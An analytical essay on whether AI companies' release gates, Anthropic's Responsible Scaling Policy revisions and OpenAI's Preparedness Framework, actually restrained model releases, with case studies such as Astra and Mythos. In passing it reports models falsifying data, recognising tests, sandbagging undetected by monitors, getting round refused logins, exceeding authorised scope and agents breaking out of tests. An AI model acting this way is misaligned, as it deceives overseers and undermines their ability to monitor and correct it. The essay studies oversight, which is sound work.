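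The release gate works only if people have agreed that a model must have less than a 5% chance of having crossed the capability threshold before a crossing is "ruled out", and companies seldom state such a figure. An optimist who puts the chance at 15% before the test, and considers that low enough, would already refuse safeguards.

How readily a company admits that it can't rule something out also depends on what it must do as a result. When Anthropic crossed its research threshold, its policy called for ambitious security projects, closer monitoring and, if it redacted its report heavily, an outside review, but didn't automatically require a pause. OpenAI's caution about Astra was more disruptive. The tighter controls took substantial engineering work and delayed research, and in August many of the model's training and testing jobs were still on hold until staff could move them to more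 secure systems.

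## Have release gates stopped or changed the release of an AI model?

A rule that requires "sufficient" safeguards could restrain a company a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how its leaders apply it. By the end of 2026, AI companies had released, restricted, delayed or withheld enough models to give some idea of how leaders apply such rules. To judge whether a rule restrained a company or just coincided with what it would have done anyway, it helps to ask whether the company had written the criterion beforehand, whether the criterion required stopping, whether the company wanted to go ahead, and whether the outcome changed.

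A gate has restrained a company only if the answer to every question is yes. The third question is usually the hardest to answer because companies seldom publish what they would have done without the gate.

### Going round the gate

In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using the model, then confirmed that it had done so without a prior review and said that the board had approved the tests later.

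The board never refused approval, because nobody asked for it in time. The rule was clear enough, but people ignored it, and outsiders found out more than a year later only because a former employee disclosed it.

OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, was about what a release gate required. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. In its safety report, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold but would treat it as if it did. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and OpenAI listed several, including automated monitoring and a programme that reserves advanced abilities for trusted users.

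The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law by releasing a model without required safeguards. According to Fortune, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before release.

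OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report it had published with the model. According to Fortune, OpenAI wrote in that report that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.

That reading has some basis, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI published its clarification together with the model, so outsiders learned how the company interpreted its gate only after the model had passed it. OpenAI drafted the text, assessed the model and wanted the release, and it settled the ambiguity in its own favour. Courts often do the opposite with an unclear contract, interpreting it against the party that drafted it.

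The Midas Project considers this typical. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes companies consistently failing to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its collection can't show how often companies keep them. Still, the disputed safeguard didn't go away. In July, some experts questioned in Fortune whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment in models it uses on a large scale inside the company.

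### Two models on the same day

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025, is better evidence that a criterion can affect a release. Anthropic's policy then required stricter safeguards for any model that could substantially help someone with a basic technical background to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it could not rule it out, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. They included tighter security against theft of the model and software that checks conversations and blocks help with such weapons.

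On the same day, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary safeguards. The same managers, with the same worries and the same wish to sell both models, treated the two differently after their test results differed. This comparison is more useful than most because the company and the date are the same.

However, Anthropic might have given Opus 4, its most capable model, stronger protections even without a policy. A company that has already built the safeguards also loses little by turning them on, apart from frustrating some biologists whose requests the model refuses. The criterion affected how Anthropic released Opus 4, but there is no sign that it ever put the release in doubt.

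### Four weeks for Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

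OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. The company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said its safeguards were now good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

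OpenAI gave the public a more restricted version of Astra than it could have sold. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, with a wider programme for defenders to follow. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also warned customers that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

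OpenAI had written the criterion beforehand, it wanted to release the model, and the outcome changed in ways that customers could notice. OpenAI could also have argued that the criterion didn't apply, but it did not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, reports that Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser. Experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

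OpenAI could have used the word "hardened" to argue against the stricter rating, much as it had relied on "in conjunction with" six months earlier, but it accepted the rating. Perhaps it did so because of the framework, or perhaps it had become more worried in the meantime.

There is good reason to suspect that worry led to the pauses of that summer and autumn, which followed several cases in which AI agents broke out of their tests or reached outside systems without permission. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. But *Path to Astra* dates the two-week pause to the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI would probably have paused then even if it had never written a cyber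 threshold.

The framework is more likely to have caused the restrictions on Astra itself, including the monitoring that OpenAI required whenever Astra used tools. Customers could see little of this work or of the delays it caused to research, so it would have brought OpenAI little publicity. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, which the framework allowed if the safeguards were good enough.

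OpenAI's leaders also wrote in August that they needed an approach that "extends beyond" their existing framework, and Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Given these statements, they would probably have slowed down even without a rule, though perhaps by less, or on different work.

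Outsiders also cannot tell how long the delay was. OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first announcement, but it had not published an earlier release date. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay, which is at least a second source for the intention.

### What the testers could not tell

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leaders agreed. The outside testers did not make that judgment. Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

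Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, though on their face an enormous improvement, "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". In 41% of Apollo's samples at one high setting, and 51% at the highest, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors, ran out of time to complete tests on longer tasks, and made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall.

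Apollo's statement was about what its own tests could establish, and it applied to misalignment as much as to alignment. Apollo did not advise against the release in that statement. Critics have attributed a stronger claim to the testers. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, told her audience that they "couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway". Still, a company that releases a model after such a caveat is relying on its own evidence.

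Apollo's caveat matters most to people who already disagree about a model's risk. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 40% chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and an optimist thinks 5%. Suppose also that a well-behaved model always passes the test and a badly behaved one passes 90% of the time, because it usually detects that it is being tested.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
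| Chance of misbehaviour before the test | 40% | 5% |
| After a pass, if bad models pass 90% of the time | 37.5% | 4.5% |
| After a pass, if bad models pass 10% of the time | 6% | 0.5% |

A good test would bring the two within six percentage points of each other, but a poor test would leave both almost where they started, so whichever of them has the final say would decide.

OpenAI's argument for the release has a similar difficulty. One of the main ways to supervise a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less revealing than Sol's, and said so prominently in its *Safety overview* (2026) on release day. It went ahead because Astra had broken safety restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests. But if Astra often recognises tests, those results are weaker evidence, and OpenAI has more need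 to monitor Astra's reasoning. Transformer called this combination "a recipe for a model that is very hard to monitor or control".

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 times for Sol. The difference was about as large when OpenAI left out tasks on which either model had mentioned a possible test. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only when it detected a test, though a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them. Monitors with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught far more misbehaviour than monitors with access only to its reasoning. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its report that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

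A capability threshold works only if the model does its best in the test. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the first layer of OpenAI's standard monitoring detected almost none of this. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would underperform without being told to. But a model that did could stay below a threshold it had actually crossed. This concern applies to the areas in which OpenAI rated Astra below Critical, but not to cybersecurity, where Astra did well enough to trigger the rule.

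### Held back without a rule

Astra came out within weeks of its first public warning. Anthropic had kept a model from the public for longer that spring. In April 2026, it announced in its safety report for Claude Mythos Preview that it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in ability. Instead, a limited set of partners would use the model to improve their cyber defences. Anthropic stated that this decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

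Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its ability to hack software. According to Zvi's *Claude Mythos*, releasing it would have given any paying customer previously unknown ways into nearly all the software on Earth, including every major operating system and browser. He described it as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer had initially withheld from all public use. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy covered hacking, so the model could be too dangerous to sell and still not meet any criterion for stopping.

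The policy did require Anthropic to publish a risk analysis of any significantly more capable model it released. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company failed to do so when the policy required it. If that is right, Anthropic went far beyond its policy on access but fell short of it on disclosure. The people involved may well have thought that access was the part that mattered, but a pre-commitment is supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

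The restriction lasted until Anthropic found a safer way to sell such a model. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with additional safeguards, and kept an older model available for customers who didn't want those safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead.

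An executive who thought the danger was exaggerated could have released Mythos in February, and colleagues would have had no threshold in the policy to cite against it. The decision is therefore good evidence about Anthropic's managers in 2026 but poor evidence about the gate's effect.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, a successor to one it had launched three weeks earlier. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors, but Jain described a trade-off. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle finishes more work, but it is also more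 likely to go round obstacles that somebody put there deliberately.

A "bar" sounds like a pass criterion, and OpenAI had by then introduced alignment tests that could block a model from internal use, but Jain gave no figure. The limit can't have been zero, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which tried to get round a barrier such as a refused login in 19% of runs in one of its tests (Sol did so in 64%). These were mostly low-stakes situations, and OpenAI ran them without its other controls. If OpenAI had published its limit beforehand, outsiders could compare the two models and see whether the later one had failed or whether OpenAI had raised the bar after a bad month.

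OpenAI seems to have wanted the model to succeed, since it had spent money on it. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* attributed the delay to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. But the delay was also convenient, because AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day and the industry was under pressure to show that it could be trusted. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision before OpenAI commented, which is slight evidence that the delay was not a publicity exercise, though companies sometimes brief newspapers themselves. GPT-6 Astra was also already on sale, so OpenAI gave up less by withholding a modest improvement than it would have by withholding its first model of that class.

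### Delays that nobody outside can see

A pause in training leaves hardly any trace, unlike withholding a finished model, which customers then can't buy. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in the week before the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont reported. On 30 November, OpenAI described the same episode as a pause in both training and evaluation, "at a real competitive cost". It did not quantify that cost or say how long the pause lasted.

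Confidence is a poor criterion for resuming because nobody else can check it. With NASA's hydrogen limit, by contrast, anyone who could read the gauge knew whether the team was allowed to continue. OpenAI's researchers may have had detailed requirements internally, as they did for Astra's computer systems in August, but outsiders can't tell whether a pause ended because the safeguards were ready or because a rival had released something.

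Anthropic announced the same day that it had tightened its conditions for pretraining. As a result, its next model, which was due to enter pretraining in November, would have to wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Amodei said that no specific incident or security concern had prompted the decision, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

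Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. The argument holds only if the company would otherwise have started on time and could not have used the six weeks for other useful work. Large projects often start late for ordinary reasons, and a company can describe a late start as caution.

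Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer who is openly hostile to Anthropic's account, asked how outsiders would know that the delay had happened, since they had not seen the original November date and would not see pretraining begin. Anthropic itself had supplied both the plan and the news of the delay, and it alone would decide when the work was good enough. It also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares on the stock market.

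The same critic found the best evidence that the delay was real in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its share sale. In it, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the model from theft. A company can face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus, so Tech Trenches accepted that Anthropic had probably delayed something. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

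This supports the claim of a delay, but it doesn't establish the original date or whether a safety test caused the delay. The reasons also differ somewhat between the two documents, since Amodei's essay included better alignment as well as security, perhaps only because the work had expanded between October and November.

Tech Trenches added that investors hadn't treated the delay as a cost. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, and a promise is less convincing as a sacrifice if it raises the company's share price. But the blog also pointed out that a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the six-week delay.

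A company could make its next delay easier to believe if, before anything goes wrong, it gave an outside assessor its planned start date and the conditions for starting. The assessor could later confirm, without publishing trade secrets, that the computers were available, the conditions were unmet and the company waited. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors and METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic show that companies can give outsiders some of the necessary access. Without such a record, readers will probably trust or dismiss the company as they were already inclined to.

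### Rule or worry

A published criterion clearly helped shape two of these eight decisions, on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra. In both cases, it led the company to add safeguards before release. In Astra's case, it also delayed some of the company's work, although the Hugging Face breach would have delayed part of that work anyway. No public threshold permanently blocked the release of any of these models. The longest restriction, on Mythos, was voluntary. The other three delays were based largely on standards that companies set privately or adjusted during the process.

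Most of the visible restraint therefore came from people who were already worried. Altman and Amodei had both called for the industry to slow down. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that warnings of human extinction were "doomsday narratives". A chief executive who shared that view could have released Mythos without crossing any threshold in the policy. He could also have argued, with some plausibility, that no published rule required either pause or kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. He would have had a harder time with Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra, because he would have had to dispute a test result or overrule the people who reported it.

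When outsiders accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without a required safeguard, the company could interpret its framework rather than override it. Nobody has yet seen how leaders who think a danger is imaginary respond when a gate clearly and publicly requires them to stop a major release.

Defenders of gates can reasonably reply that people need information before they can worry about a model, and that the frameworks created teams to look for dangerous abilities and report them to the people in charge. OpenAI might not have known by 7 August what Astra could do if nobody had been testing it against a threshold. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra could also point to tests. On this view, the gates brought bad news to OpenAI's leaders, which the Shuttle's Flight Readiness Review failed to do at NASA. That is a benefit, but it depends on having a leader who takes the news seriously.

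| Decision | Was the criterion written beforehand? | Did it say stop? | Did the company want to go ahead? | Did the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Yes, approval by a joint board | Nobody asked the board first | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | Only until stricter safeguards were in place | Yes | Released with those safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes, in ambiguous wording | Disputed | Yes | Released with cyber safeguards but, critics allege, without required ones against misalignment |
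| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No threshold covered hacking | No | Not to the general public | Limited to partners, by choice |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Yes | Only until safeguards were sufficient | Yes | Some work delayed; advanced cyber access limited |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A "bar" with no published figure | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Probably | Withheld |
| OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation, September 2026 | A general duty to have safeguards, with no specific public trigger | OpenAI's leaders judged that it should stop | Probably not, after the incidents | Paused, by OpenAI's account |
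| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic tightened its conditions before starting | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Unclear | Delayed by at least six weeks, by Anthropic's account |

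## What happens when a company decides that its own commitment was a mistake?

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had crossed its threshold for automated research, its policy did not require it to stop anything. Anthropic had rewritten the policy in February and dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Under the version in force a year before the announcement, it would have had to meet a much higher security standard or explain why an exception applied.

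### Nine versions in under three years

The original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) put its models of the time at level 2 and expected the main requirements of level 3 to be "difficult, binding constraints". It would test a model every three months and whenever the model's effective compute quadrupled. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods.) If a model showed warning signs in a test and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

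Anthropic amended the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, and Anthropic keeps a log of the changes.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests no longer fixed in advance; testing every six months instead of three; new threshold for automated research | Mostly looser, but covers more |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time | Mixed |
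| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of rivals; new Risk Reports and public safety goals | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; a reminder that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Little change |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
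| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Hard to tell |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower research threshold; full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Slightly looser |

Version 2.0 weakened the trigger for a model that can copy itself and acquire resources, the example METR had used to explain the idea. In 2023, a model that passed half of a set of tasks leading up to this ability would have needed level 3 safeguards. From October 2024, such a model needed only further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought its abilities called for level 3 safeguards.

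Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3. The amended security standard left out employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected it. That may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the previous standard on the day of the release.

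The wording on pauses changed as follows:

| Version | Anthropic's words | When they applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to follow its safety procedures |
| 2.2 (2025) | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | When a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed level 3 security and didn't yet have it |
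| 3.4 (2026) | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | To the safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |

### When Anthropic would still delay

Since February, Anthropic has promised to delay development in only two situations, and both concern "highly capable" models, which can roughly replace or dramatically speed up a large team of top researchers. If Anthropic had such a model, or soon would, and had clear evidence that no competitor was close, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could already make that argument, it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

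Neither situation covers the case pessimists fear most, a close rival with poor safeguards. If American AI companies are as close together as Amodei thinks, Anthropic is unlikely to find clear evidence of a safe lead. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold if it was unsure, but it may now carry on if it is unsure about its rivals.

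The old policy had a threshold much like the one Anthropic crossed in November, though it measured the usual rate of progress differently. It required a model at that level to have, at minimum, security good enough to stop foreign governments from stealing it. By 2026 Anthropic recommended that standard for the industry but no longer promised to meet it alone. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, described the November decision as activating part of the policy. It added that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

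Anthropic can still pause when no rule requires it to, and if its account is accurate, it did so that month when it delayed pretraining by six weeks. Without such a rule, a pessimist would have to rely on its leaders wanting to pause.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post, and together with the new policy its argument goes roughly like this:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all AI developers do, so one company's models are only part of it.
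2. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research.
3. A single company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards without help from others.
4. Governments have been slower to act on AI safety than Anthropic had hoped.
5. A company should therefore promise only what it can do alone, and recommend the rest to everyone.

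In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund mention another of the company's reasons. If a company may have to pause when it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it has an incentive not to find that out.

Whether the world is safer if Anthropic continues depends on how much risk its research and its influence on other companies remove. Suppose that its work adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, while its research and influence remove 3, but only if it stays among the leaders. Continuing then lowers the chance by 1 point. If they remove only 1 point, continuing raises it by 1 point. Anthropic makes both estimates itself, and it earns more if its influence looks large.

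A pause could also do some good in itself. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have pushed others to act. If that signal reduced the risk by another 1.5 points, pausing would be better even on the favourable estimate of Anthropic's influence.

Anthropic had rejected a similar argument in 2023. To avoid a race to the bottom, it measured the danger of a model against a world without other companies' advanced AI, explaining that another company's dangerous model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. By 2026 it was comparing a world in which it stopped with one in which it didn't, and that comparison depends heavily on how its rivals behave.

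The evidence for the third step is strongest for the highest level of security. Anthropic cites RAND, an American research institute, which judged the highest of its five security levels for AI models "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. But the new policy also moved level 4 from Anthropic's promises to its recommendations, and the company seems to object mainly to the burden of meeting that level alone.

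In its account of the fourth step, Anthropic is unusually candid about how badly the thresholds worked for settling arguments. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were so easy that passing them didn't prove the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had not expected a test result to bring the two sides much closer, and so far they seem to have been right.

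The point about incentives casts some doubt on Anthropic's own earlier test results. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of two research thresholds, which was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage anyway, which met much of what crossing the threshold would have required. But a company can also deal with a biased assessor by appointing a different one and keeping the requirement to stop.

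Anthropic came to believe that it had been a mistake to promise the stronger safeguards unilaterally. It did not argue that the models had turned out to be safer than it feared, or that the safeguards were unnecessary. It still recommends them to the industry as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. A pessimist could agree with everything Anthropic wrote about the danger and still think it should stop developing the models.

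### How binding was it?

Holden Karnofsky, who had explained if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, led the work on version 3.0 and defended it in a post. In a passage that Williams and Freund quote, he acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He also stressed how much effort the level 3 protections had taken, doubted that sufficient regulation was likely, and pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy.

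The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and commenters on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding. They argued that a promise doesn't count as one if the company revises it when it starts to constrain its actions.

The early texts partly support both sides. "Implied" is accurate, since Anthropic wrote in 2023 that following its safety levels "implies" a commitment to pause, and announced that the system "implicitly requires" one. But Anthropic then spelled the commitment out, and told the British government that this was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". On the day Anthropic published the policy, Hatfield-Dodds (2023), who worked there, posted that he was "delighted that Anthropic has formally committed" to it.

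Karnofsky is also right that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise. The first version allowed updates with the board's approval. But Anthropic expected most of them to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting a test. The only substantial loosening it mentioned was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then it would act only in consultation with governments. Anthropic called version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A careful reader of the 2023 policy would have expected amendments, but probably not a comprehensive rewrite without such an emergency.

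By then Anthropic had already widened the exception. From version 2.0, a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did this, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were therefore conditional in principle. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might weaken because of its rivals, whereas under the new policy it starts from weaker ones and may have to do more because of what its rivals do.

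Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on closer reading. They had never thought a pause very likely, and they would rather the company be honest about what it would do than make a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company and explain its reasons for going ahead.

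They also welcomed the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. One goal was for the company to find ways round its models' safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. That looks like real progress, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result. Missing the goal would not have stopped a release, so such a goal may speed up safety work without acting as a gate.

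Their preference for honesty has a weakness, however. Even if a company would probably break a promise, having made it can make breaking it more damaging. Williams and Freund recognise this. They expected a release without adequate safeguards to attract scrutiny from the public, and perhaps regulators, under the old policy, but a Risk Report that admitted to unacceptable danger and justified the release anyway to attract much less. They also worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would copy the weaker promise without the extra disclosure. If only collective action can solve the problem, they argued, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei (2026) has since proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when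 something looks wrong, and Anthropic's policy for now relies mostly on the company's willingness to do so.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI still requires sufficient safeguards, but it also allows an exception. When it announced its current Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

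OpenAI's trigger is easier to observe than Anthropic's old one. OpenAI has to wait for a rival to release a system, whereas Anthropic could have acted because a rival was on track to pass a threshold, which might have been little more than a rumour. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's system is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable. A careless company's release could therefore lead a more careful company to loosen its gate, without either consulting anyone.

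In September 2026 Sam Altman said that frameworks of this kind had looked mainly at finished models. The exception has the same limitation. A rival could use a dangerous model in-house for months and gain a large advantage without triggering it. OpenAI's leaders would then face pressure to relax their requirements but have no clause that allowed it, so they might amend the framework instead. Altman's complaint can also lead to stricter rules, and OpenAI later described safety reviews for earlier stages of a model's life.

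### The cheapest way round

Amending a gate harms a company less than overriding it, because the company breaks no promise on the day it decides to go ahead. Suppose a company would gain 100 by going ahead with a model that its gate has blocked, but would lose 105 in sanctions and reputation by overriding the gate. It would then stop. If it could amend the gate first and lose only 25 from bad publicity, it would go ahead and gain 75 overall. A gate restrains a company only if both overriding and amending it would lose the company more than it would gain by going ahead.

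On the same figures, a company that thinks the trigger has a 5% chance of occurring gains about 5 on average by removing it, so it wouldn't accept a loss of 25 to do so. It would accept that loss only if it thought the chance was above 25%. A company that accepts a lot of criticism to loosen a gate nobody has yet reached may therefore well expect to reach it. Anthropic came close to admitting this when it wrote that the situation it feared "looks likely enough that we want to prepare".

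Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions about its models and also draft the policy amendments that the board approves. Unlike the presidents who scrapped their predecessors' drone rules, Amodei was running the company when it made the promise, so a change of leadership doesn't explain the change of policy.

Anthropic can change its policy with little notice. Version 2.2 required it to publish a change before the change took effect, while version 3.4 allows it to publish on the same day. Neither version sets a minimum notice period or exempts models already in training or under test, so a new rule can apply to a model whose results the company has already seen. The 2023 policy described how this might happen. If a test stopped a training run and Anthropic then decided that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests,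 amend the policy and resume, though training would stay paused in the meantime.

That provision is less suspicious than it sounds, because a company that can't replace a bad test will waste time on false alarms or learn to ignore them. If a rule about a fast-moving technology has a 20% chance of becoming seriously wrong each year, the chance that it has gone wrong within three years is about 49%. Anthropic wrote its first policy when its models did little more than chat. By 2026, its models could use computers and carry out long tasks on their own.

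Anthropic's review of the policy's first year, published with version 2.0, gives a smaller example. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and explained that the delay had allowed better testing. It then extended the interval for testing from three months to six, because frequent rounds left too little time to improve the tests. It had also replaced some of its sample tasks with what it considered better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. An engineer would probably approve of both decisions. A pessimist would notice that Anthropic kept breaking small rules, judged that each breach posed minimal risk, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

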